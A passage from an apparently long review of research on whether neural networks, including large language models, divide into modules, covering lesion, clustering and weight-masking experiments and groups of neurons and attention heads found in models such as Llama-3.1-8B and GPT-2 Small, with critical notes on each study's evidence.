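|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
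| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |

Across all four ways of dividing the networks, the Fisher statistic for damage was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. But the average damage was below 1 in 13 of the 20. VGG-16's average of 1.21 corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of a typical random group, and the CIFAR-10 network's 0.68 corresponds to about half.

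These results are compatible because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to groups near the top of the ranking. Suppose a network has ten groups, and removing a random group of the same size lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing any one of three groups lowers accuracy by 4 points, more than removing any of the random groups it is compared with. Removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 1 point, which ranks 15th out of 20. The Fisher statistic is then 1.33, well above chance. The average damage is only 0.87, calculated as the mean of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's damage and μ is the mean damage for its random comparison groups. The clustering has found a few unusually important groups, but most of its groups matter less than random ones.

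Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they want to screen networks for groups that deserve closer study. Such a case is much weaker evidence that the whole network consists of modules.

### Coherent for features but not for classes

The groups usually responded coherently to images. The visualization score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases, but in none of the four cases for the small convolutional network. Coherence by class was rare. Lesions affected classes more unevenly than chance would predict in only 2 of 20 cases, both in the CIFAR-10 network. In VGG-16, lesions to the clusters affected the classes more evenly than lesions to random groups did.

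So the groups may correspond to intermediate visual jobs that serve many classes. For example, Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two half-width digits placed side by side, and almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. Such a division is easiest to find in the first layer, because its neurons connect directly to the pixels, but the result shows that clustering can recover a real division.

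Redundancy could produce some of the same results. If a group consists of near copies of one neuron, a single image will activate them all. Lesioning the group removes every copy, whereas lesioning a random group would probably leave some. Because dropout hardly changed the number of groups, Lange and colleagues later concluded that it raises Q by making neurons within a group behave like copies of each other. They suggested that the same effect may explain why dropout made weights more clusterable.

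Hod and colleagues checked in two ways whether redundancy explained their results. First, groups based on correlated activity should contain more redundant neurons than groups based on weights, yet they were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should reduce redundancy. The Fisher statistic for damage fell for the two weight-based divisions, from 1.50 to 1.27 and from 1.15 to 0.94, but rose for the two activity-based ones. The visualization scores printed for these networks are identical to the lesion results, evidently because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them whether the groups remained coherent. Redundancy is probably not the whole explanation, but these checks don't rule out a large role for it.

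The results also depend on how the lesion is made. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that a naive way of switching off attention heads in GPT-2 Small gave results almost uncorrelated with those of a corrected version, and that the five heads that seemed most important under one method were all different from the five under the other. The study recommends matched random controls, like those Hod and colleagues used, along with fresh data and a performance measure that has room to fall.

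### Learning which weights a task needs

Hod and colleagues lesioned whole neurons. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that this can be too coarse, because two computations may pass through the same neuron while using different connections. They compared neurons to wires, with the weights doing the actual work. They also began from a task instead of a cluster, and searched for the weights that the task needs:

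1. Train a network normally, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), and it starts at 0.9.
3. At each step, draw a mask of ones and zeros with these probabilities. Multiply every weight by its entry in the mask and run the network on examples of the target task only.
4. Adjust the numbers l to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ l, that pushes every probability down. A weight tends to survive only if losing it costs more in errors than keeping it costs in penalty.
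5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The mask is binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change the computation. But a choice between zero and one has no useful gradient, the slope that training follows. The researchers therefore compute s = σ(l − ln(ln U₁/ln U₂)) from a trainable number l and two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1. They keep the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l), but calculate the gradient for l as if the result were s.

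The result depends partly on α, the strength of the penalty. If α is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and tasks seem to share more weights than they do, and if it is too high, the mask loses weights that the task needs. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues first trained a mask on the network's full task, raised α until performance began to drop, and then reduced it slightly.

A successful mask shows that the weights it keeps are sufficient for the task. To test whether they are also necessary, the researchers inverted the mask, removing those weights and restoring the rest. If two tasks use separate modules, inverting the mask for one should destroy performance on that task and spare the other, whereas if they share weights, it should harm both.

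### Addition and multiplication

The first network had to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output.

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
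|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Addition mask | 100 | 0 |
| All except the addition mask | 13 | 69 |
| Multiplication mask | 1 | 100 |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 |

With each mask applied, the network could still do the operation that mask was trained on, but not the other. This alone is weak evidence of separate modules. While a mask is being trained on addition, the input that selects the operation never changes, so the mask can remove the part that switches between operations along with the parts that multiply. In fact, when the researchers asked for a product with the addition mask in place, the feedforward network tended to give the sum.

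The inverted masks are more informative. The network still got 69 percent of products right without the addition weights, but it failed at both operations without the multiplication weights. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, presumably including many that addition also needs. The two masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and least in between. A recurrent network showed even less separation, scoring 6 percent or lower on both operations under either inverted mask. Neither network met the standard of double dissociation. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks tend somewhat to use different weights for different functions, but that the separation is limited.

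Experiments with masks led to a different conclusion about the classes in CIFAR-10 than Hod and colleagues' lesions did. When Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, a small convolutional network's accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, with only small losses on the others. They kept the output layer's connections to the missing class, so the drop came from changes in earlier layers. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network mistook airplanes for birds and ships, which often share their blue backgrounds. A network could have class-specific weights without class-specific clusters if those weights are spread over many neurons. But the procedure may exaggerate how specific these weights are. If the training images contain no airplanes, every answer of "airplane" is an error, so training favors masks that remove anything supporting that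 answer.

Other research has found networks with separate parts for broader categories. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dobs and others in which networks trained to recognize both faces and objects developed a specialized subnetwork for each.

### Specializing without reusing

Csordás and colleagues distinguished two properties of a modular solution. Specialization means using different modules for very different functions, and reuse means using the same module wherever the same function is needed. Reuse would let every example of addition improve the same module, and would let a network that had learned to add in one context add in another.

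To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, again keeping the last two digits. The operation and the range of numbers were identical, but each sum had its own input and output neurons. A feedforward network cannot pass two different sums through the same weights at once, so the researchers presented one pair at a time and set the other to zero. One adder would have been enough. These are the accuracies in percent:

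| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92 | 21 |

The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. The recurrent network separated the two sums, a + b and c + d, even more cleanly. Removing its weights for a + b left 2 percent accuracy on a + b, compared with 1 percent for guessing, and 100 percent on c + d. Removing its weights for c + d left 99 percent accuracy on a + b and 2 percent on c + d.

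To check whether masks can detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which forced both sums through the same hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

Two different operations with shared inputs and outputs had more weights in common than two identical operations with separate ones. The location of the inputs and outputs seems to affect weight sharing more than the operation does. The researchers' explanation is that reuse requires routing. To use one adder for both a + b and c + d, a network must bring both pairs to it in the same form, then send the two results to different places. An ordinary network has no mechanism for moving data unchanged, so the same weights have to learn both the routing and the arithmetic, and it may be easier to learn addition a second time.

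They found a similar result when one network learned to classify digits under a series of different pixel scramblings. Only the first layer had to change to undo each new scrambling, and the researchers let it change freely. The later layers could have stayed the same, but the overlap with earlier tasks remained below 20 percent until the network began to run out of free weights.

### Failures on new combinations

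Reuse matters for systematic generalization, the ability to apply the same rules to new combinations of familiar parts. Csordás and colleagues studied it with SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must translate into moves. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, "jump" appears in training only on its own, while other verbs also appear in combinations. Ordinary networks trained on this version do badly on combinations that contain "jump".

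The network may have learned general rules but failed to classify "jump" as a verb like the others. Or it may have learned no general rules, only patterns for when to produce each move. To test which was true, the researchers first trained networks on all kinds of commands, so that the weights could handle "jump" in any combination. They then trained a mask on the restricted set. If the network used the same rules for every verb, the mask should have kept the weights for those rules, because the other verbs depend on them. But with the mask applied, both a recurrent network and a transformer became much worse at combinations with "jump". In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for that move.

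Csordás and colleagues took this as evidence for the second explanation. They found the same pattern in transformers trained on school mathematics, where masks trained on easy problems removed weights needed for hard problems of the same kind. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because even a network with general rules needs some connections that link the rules to the word "jump". A mask trained on examples where "jump" appears only on its own can remove those connections without hurting performance on those examples. The experiments also used small networks trained on narrow tasks, so they don't show how much a large language model reuses its parts.

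*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, by Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), studies reuse with a different kind of mask. They trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once from two seven-digit binary numbers. A penalty during training pushed many weights toward zero. They then set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each task, they kept roughly the most influential quarter of each layer's weights. Each resulting subnetwork did better on its own task than on the others.

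Without retraining, they then fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with a, into the multiplication subnetwork, which gave a(a + b). With strong penalties, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's answer. So parts of a network can be reusable even if the network doesn't reuse them. But the researchers did the routing themselves, by rounding each intermediate result to zeros and ones and re-entering it in the format of the original inputs. Csordás and colleagues think this step is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

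All five tasks used the same inputs but had separate output neurons, and the weights were widely shared in early layers and more specialized in later ones, which fits the earlier findings about inputs and outputs. The separation was modest in at least some conditions. In networks trained with extra emphasis on ab or a(a + b), a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own task exceeded its average on the other four by only 16 to 19 percentage points. Shi and colleagues scored each binary digit separately, so even a subnetwork that could not do a task would get many digits right.

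### Whether a trained mask finds a module or creates one

Training a mask is a form of learning, even though the weights stay fixed. In 2019 Hattie Zhou and others showed that training only a mask can make a network of random, untrained weights perform a task reasonably well. A successful mask might therefore combine parts of a trained network into a new solution instead of revealing the one the network already uses. Csordás and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty.

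They tested this by masking only about half of a network's layers. If the mask had built a new computation, its internal signals would probably not have worked with the unmasked layers. In almost every case, accuracy dropped only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network trained on the double-addition task, with its early layers masked. A smaller version behaved like the others, and the researchers suspected that the large network combined several alternative pathways, some of which the mask had cut in half. The masks were also repeatable, as pairs trained separately for the same two CIFAR-10 classes shared, on average, 93 percent of their combined weights.

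These checks make it unlikely that the masks usually create something unrelated to the original network, but they do not show that each mask finds the only place where a function is located. When the researchers inverted the double-addition masks in the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was around 90 percent on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The network evidently contained several subnetworks that could add, so the near-separation in the table above depends partly on removing connections in the first and last layers. When the researchers repeated the test with those layers reduced to the weights needed for the full task, accuracy fell to 7 or 8 percent on the targeted sum and was about 62 percent on the other.

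Shi and colleagues' method doesn't train a mask, so it has less freedom to build a solution. But if two weights can replace each other, silencing either one changes little, so both may seem unimportant. The researchers also choose in advance what share of the weights to keep, so the size of a subnetwork is partly their decision.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods, including causal ones such as lesions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, using standard statistics, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For masks, one such test would be to repeat the whole procedure on untrained networks and see how much of the apparent modularity remains.

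Saha and colleagues applied this kind of control to their search for directions in activation space, which also involves training and so could create the modules it appears to find. After training the search to separate an image's content from its artistic style, they gave it two properties that cannot be independent, the exact content of an image and the category of the digit in it. The search failed to separate them, whereas a method that created modules should have succeeded. It also found nothing above chance with random labels.

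Their lesions of directions gave clearer dissociations than the masks had for addition and multiplication. Networks trained to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus were 87 percent accurate on both tasks. Removing the directions for motion lowered motion accuracy to 51 percent but color accuracy only to 84, and removing those for color lowered color accuracy to 56 percent but motion accuracy only to 85. Removing the remaining directions, which the search had assigned to neither task, lowered both to 72 percent. Two functions can thus be separable and still both depend on other, shared directions, which testing only the directions selected for each task would miss.

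### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Lesioning or masking part of a network shows how that part affects the output. Another approach is to group neurons that do similar things, which requires a definition of "similar". Two neurons might count as similar because they respond to the same inputs or because they have the same effect on the output. For example, one neuron in a digit classifier could respond to a loop at the top of the image and another to a loop at the bottom, while both raise the score for "8".

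Lange and colleagues call the first kind of similarity upstream and the second downstream. They measured each in two ways. The upstream measures were how strongly two neurons' activity varied together across images, and whether both neurons were sensitive to changes in the same pixels. One downstream measure compared how small changes in each neuron's activity would shift the ten output scores. The other was the size of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the network's error and hᵢ and hⱼ are the two neurons' activities. This is large when the effect of changing one neuron's activity on the error depends strongly on the other's activity. They also used a normalized version of each measure, for eight measures in all.

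They applied these to 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and to 500 untrained networks. For every layer and every measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Most layers divided into two to six groups.

Upstream measures usually agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little, contrary to the expectation that all eight measures would broadly agree. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it cannot be a sign of learned modules. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

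The networks were tiny, and it isn't clear that digit recognition has a natural modular solution. The downstream measures also concern very small changes in activity, which may not predict the effect of removing a neuron altogether. Still, the distinction between upstream and downstream measures helps make sense of Hod and colleagues' results. Most of their divisions passed on the visualization score, which is an upstream measure because it depends on which images activate a group. Most failed on damage by class, a downstream measure, which is possible because neurons that respond to the same visual feature need not serve the same class.

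In an earlier method, *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) grouped neurons by their correlations with every input and every output together. One of the networks predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from the previous 36 months of prices. Its three main groups of neurons had similar correlations with the three predictions but drew on different months, and two of them reflected seasonal patterns. Comparing neurons only by their correlations with the outputs would make these three groups look like one.

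Watanabe's method produces a tree of nested groups, from one group containing every neuron down to single neurons, so researchers don't have to choose the number of groups in advance. But Watanabe acknowledged that there is no way to determine which method of comparing neurons gives the best tree, because no one has mathematically defined how interpretable a grouping is.

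## Groups of neurons and attention heads in dense language models

Most of the networks in these lesion and masking experiments were small and did narrow tasks. A large language model is harder to divide because it does so many things that nobody can list its subtasks in advance. Researchers have tried grouping its feed-forward neurons, attention heads and weight matrices, using very different tests to decide whether the groups are real.

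### Sorting neurons into experts after training

A transformer's feed-forward layer is easy to split up. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output. Leaving out biases,

FFN(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so an engineer can sort the neurons into groups and add up each group separately without changing the model's output. If all the neurons in a group have activations near zero for some token, the model can skip that group at little cost.

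Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, used this property to turn trained dense transformers into mixture-of-experts models with the same parameters. They split the feed-forward neurons into groups that served as experts, and built routers to choose which groups to run for each input. On various tasks, the converted models kept over 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward parameters. Using 25 percent made the models about twice as fast.

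A model needs only a fraction of its feed-forward neurons for any one input. But this doesn't show that each group of neurons has an identifiable function, because a group can be inactive for most inputs and still contain neurons with unrelated roles.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested more directly whether neurons group by function. They studied transformers built with experts and dense transformers whose neurons they had sorted into experts after training. In both, neurons specialized in the same function tended to be in the same experts. Perturbing the activations of those experts significantly affected the corresponding function, so the experts contributed to it. The modular structure also became stable early in training, before the individual neurons did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a transformer first forms its modules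 and then learns the finer functions of neurons within them.

In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) used this structure to fine-tune ordinary language models as MoE models without adding parameters.

### Finding groups without naming their functions

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a November 2026 study by Shilov, Fel and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for groups by starting from the neurons rather than from a list of functions. Researchers who start from a list can find only groups that match it. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each.

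1. Run the model on a prompt and score each neuron by |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron were silent. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Repeat this for about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
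3. Divide the graph into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain. A resolution setting controls how fine the groups are, and the researchers pooled the results of six settings.
4. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which make the lists for more than a fifth of prompts, and keep only groups of up to 128 neurons.

The researchers also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviors they already knew depended on few neurons, so prior knowledge partly guided the search.

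They then tested the groups with lesions on about ten million new prompts. They measured each lesion's effect with the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the lesion, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the lesion changes nothing. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the lesion cut that token's probability to about 50 percent, and 0.2 means a cut to about 82 percent.

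A group passes on a given prompt if it meets three conditions in the same set of one or more layers. It counts as necessary if switching off its neurons in those layers produces a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, produces a divergence of at most 0.2. Switching off both the group and those other neurons must also produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise, a group could look sufficient simply because the prediction didn't depend on those layers.

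The test for whether a group is "sufficient" leaves all attention heads and all other layers intact. Passing it shows that the group can stand in for the feed-forward neurons of its own layers. This is much weaker than separability, because nobody has shown that the group could work without the rest of the network.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Its core is six neurons, each in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14. Shilov and colleagues tested these neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They chose the prompts without checking whether the group was active.

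| Neurons switched off in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| Six chosen at random | Near 0 |

Ten of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most predictions. The group is also specific to prompts ending in the article "an", which made up 99.7 percent of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests.

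No single neuron in the group is necessary. On 100 prompts where the group passed, the researchers kept only the group and the always-on neurons in the six layers, then removed the group's members in every combination. Removing any one member left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six members. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Testing the neurons only one at a time would therefore have led to the conclusion that none of them mattered. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

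Other groups determine whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there", close parentheses, complete the phrase "each other" or do arithmetic. The model normally continues "799 = 17 x" with 47, but without a group of 42 neurons its top answer is 43.

### One prompt in ten

For 10.3 percent of the new prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests within at least one layer. When Shilov and colleagues required the same group to pass across at least four layers, the figure fell to 8.7 percent, and when they required at least twelve, it fell to 3.3 percent. Groups of up to 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 percent of prompts.

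To estimate how many groups would pass by chance, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the real groups covered 9.9 percent of new prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9 percent. The difference of about seven percentage points depends on which neurons are grouped together. Shuffled groups probably pass because some neurons are influential enough to matter in any group. This comparison required only one layer, so it doesn't show how often shuffled groups would pass if four or twelve were required.

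For the other 89.7 percent of prompts, no group passed in any layer. Some of those predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to be sufficient. Others may depend on small groups that the method missed, perhaps because the behavior was rare in the data. The algorithm also puts each neuron in only one group at each resolution, which can break up groups that share members. The researchers looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they could not find groups that work across several positions. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, so 10.3 percent is not an upper limit on how much of the model's behavior depends on small groups.

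It also does not mean that researchers can explain a tenth of the model's behavior, because a prompt counts even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution and the rest of the computation remains unexplained.

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort 5,281 of the groups by what they do. The last column gives the share of prompts that these groups explain.

| Behavior | Groups (%) | Explained prompts (%) |
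|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Holding down the probability of a token | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Formatting | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Completing words | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Copying, recall and arithmetic | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Grammar | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Anything else | 5.3 | 2.5 |

Groups for topics, such as football or abstract algebra, explain very few prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, and the method finds frequent behaviors more easily than rare ones. Still, the small modules it found in this model mostly handle wording and form rather than topics.

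### Five communities of attention heads

Shilov and colleagues connected neurons according to their effects on millions of prompts. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (August 2026), Richard Wang needed no prompts to build a graph of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, because he calculated it from the weights. Like Li and colleagues, he scored each link by the size of the product RW, where W is the matrix that one head writes with and R is the matrix that a later head reads with. He then corrected for the size of the two matrices:

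C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The bars stand for the measure of size that Li and colleagues used. C lies between 0 and 1, and for randomly oriented matrices C² averages 1/768, where 768 is the length of GPT-2 Small's hidden state. Each pair of heads has three possible links, because the later head uses the hidden state to compute its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. He kept the 1,051 of 28,512 possible links that were unusually strong for their type and for the distance between the two layers.

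The Louvain algorithm divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity Q of 0.283. Louvain depends partly on chance. In ten runs with different random seeds, nine gave five communities and one gave six, and Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the main division and the others and never fell below 0.67. The division is therefore fairly stable, but all ten runs used the same graph of the same trained model, so another training run might produce different communities.

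A Q of 0.283 is weak evidence of modules on its own, because the study does not compare it with the Q of random graphs. By a standard approximation, the best division of a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 equally weighted links, one for each linked pair in the study's graph, has a Q of about 0.27. The approximation ignores link weights and the order of the layers, but it suggests that 0.283 may be little higher than expected by chance.

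Lesioning heads gives much better evidence. The community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Richard Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. He then lesioned selected heads by fixing each one's output at its average value, so that it no longer depended on the input.

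| Heads frozen | Copying advantage lost |
|---|---|
| The whole community (30) | 94.7% |
| Random sets matched by size and layer (median) | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The other 25 heads in the community | 72.9% |

The losses from the two parts of the community add up to more than the loss from the whole, so the parts probably duplicate some of each other's work, as the neurons for "an" do. The community was defined from the weights alone, yet it contained nearly everything the model needed for this task.

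The evidence covers only one of the five communities, which he chose because its function was known. Freezing it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by about two thirds. The loss of copying may explain part of that increase, but lesions to one community can't establish a double dissociation.

He repeated the lesion in five other models, with less clear results in some. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, a large share of the model. Freezing it removed 97.1 percent of the copying advantage, while freezing the same number of heads from outside it removed 2.9 percent. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets of heads from outside the community removed 63.5 percent, so the result for that model is weak evidence about modules.

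### Weight matrices and human skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped much larger units, the weight matrices of three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna). Each layer has four of these matrices in attention and three in the feed-forward part. They call each matrix a module, but only the groups of matrices could count as modules under the definition above.

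The researchers took 53 skills from the cognitive science literature, such as planning, working memory and empathy. They had ChatGPT 3.5 label up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills each question required. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that mattered least for it. They scored each matrix by multiplying the share of its weights that remained by 1 minus the change in accuracy. For example, if 80 percent of a matrix's weights remained and accuracy fell by 0.1, its score was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

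Combining the two sets of results gave each matrix a score for each skill. The researchers connected matrices that had high scores for the same skills, ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and merged the results into communities. These communities had significantly different mixes of skills, but that is weak evidence of specialization because the researchers had grouped the matrices by their skills. The skill labels are also doubtful, because they include echoic memory, which is memory for sounds, although the models only read text.

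The researchers also grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on and compared these groups with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, which is no better than chance and counts against a division by human categories.

Second, they fine-tuned each community on datasets that matched its skills, leaving the other matrices unchanged. Accuracy did not differ significantly from fine-tuning a random subset of the same size, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. The communities changed more than the random subsets, but without any clear benefit.

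This null result has limits. The random subsets contained matrices of the same type as the community's, taken from only one or two layers away, and neighboring layers may do similar work. Fine-tuning also tests what a part of the model can learn, which may differ from what that part did before fine-tuning. Lesioning each community would have tested its original function more directly.

### Dividing neurons and texts together

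In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) into groups. They used 8,400 texts, 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For every neuron and text, they recorded the average size of the neuron's activation, relative to its usual level.

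Their method divides the neurons and the texts into K matching pairs of groups, without using the seven categories. It maximizes the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own pair, multiplied by a score for balance:

B = K / Σ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Here |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in pair k. The score prevents the method from making one huge pair and several tiny ones. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, B is 2,500 for two pairs of 50 neurons and 50 texts each, but only about 198 for one pair of 90 and 90 and another of 10 and 10. The algorithm starts from an initial division, moves each neuron to the group that gives the best total score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

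The researchers compared the algorithm with five standard clustering methods, including k-means and spectral clustering. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten groups, it scored 25.2 on its own objective, against 16.9 for the best of the others. Since the other methods aren't designed to maximize that objective, the comparison mainly shows that the algorithm works as intended.

A more independent test used each group's average activation to predict which of the seven categories a new text belonged to. Random guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a simple linear classifier for the same model.

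| Number of groups | New method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The groups clearly carry information about the kind of text, but with ten or more groups, the advantage over ordinary clustering is only two or three points. None of the comparison methods divides the neurons at random, so the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on choosing good groups.

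Yu and colleagues also had a language model describe the texts that activated each group most. When they divided the 3-billion-parameter model into ten groups, one was for algorithmic programming. When they divided it into twenty, that group split into more specialized ones, such as debugging and system programming. These results show that the groups respond to different kinds of text, but they don't show that the model needs a particular group for programming or writing, because Yu and colleagues did not lesion the groups.

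### Activity, effect and location

The studies grouped different units and set very different standards for success.

| Study | Units | Main test | Where a group lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoEfication* | Feed-forward neurons | Performance with only some groups running | Within one layer |
| *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* | Feed-forward neurons | Perturbing groups | Within one layer |
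| Shilov and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Removing a group, or everything else in its layers | Often two or three layers, sometimes about 15 |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | Attention heads | Freezing one community | At least 8 of 12 layers |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Fine-tuning communities | Strong links between communities |
| Yu and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Predicting the kind of text | Many layers, with different peaks |

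The studies probably disagree about subjects partly because what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron affects. Yu and colleagues grouped neurons by activity and found groups for programming and writing. Shilov and colleagues used a score that also reflects a neuron's effect on the next token, and found mostly phrases, formatting and grammar. When they repeated their search using activity alone, the groups covered only 2.5 to 2.7 percent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups did. Yu and colleagues' groups are much larger and were found by a different procedure, so this result doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason to disable those groups and measure the effect before treating them as working parts of the model.

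The groups that passed lesion tests can be small but spread across layers. The six neurons for "an" make up about one in 76,000 of the model's feed-forward neurons, but each is in a different layer. In GPT-2 Small, linked heads are typically five layers apart. Searching a single layer would find only parts of these groups. Yu and colleagues' larger groups also extend across many layers, although some are concentrated at certain depths. In the 3-billion-parameter model, neurons for short, direct queries were most common in layers 1 and 2 and those for programming in layer 23, while those for translation and linguistics were spread fairly evenly.

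Most of these methods put each unit in only one group, but parts with different functions may also overlap. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, allowed overlap in a small transformer with 58 million parameters, trained to edit strings of symbols. For each of ten operations, they trained a mask to find the activations that the model needed. The same procedure recovered every relevant neuron in artificial transformers whose working parts they knew in advance, which is evidence that it can find real circuits.

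The sets for related operations overlapped noticeably. The sets for repeating a string, swapping its first and last symbols and doubling its last symbol could also perform much of the task of copying a string unchanged. This looks more like reuse than what happened in Csordás and colleagues' network, which learned addition twice. One possible reason is that the string operations share inputs and outputs, unlike the two additions.

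## Training dense networks to become modular

The language models in the previous section formed groups of neurons and heads even though their training was not designed to produce them. Researchers have also modified training to make dense networks develop more distinct parts. These methods usually reduce performance somewhat, and parts that look distinct in a diagram are not necessarily easier to understand.

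### Why ordinary training does not favor modules

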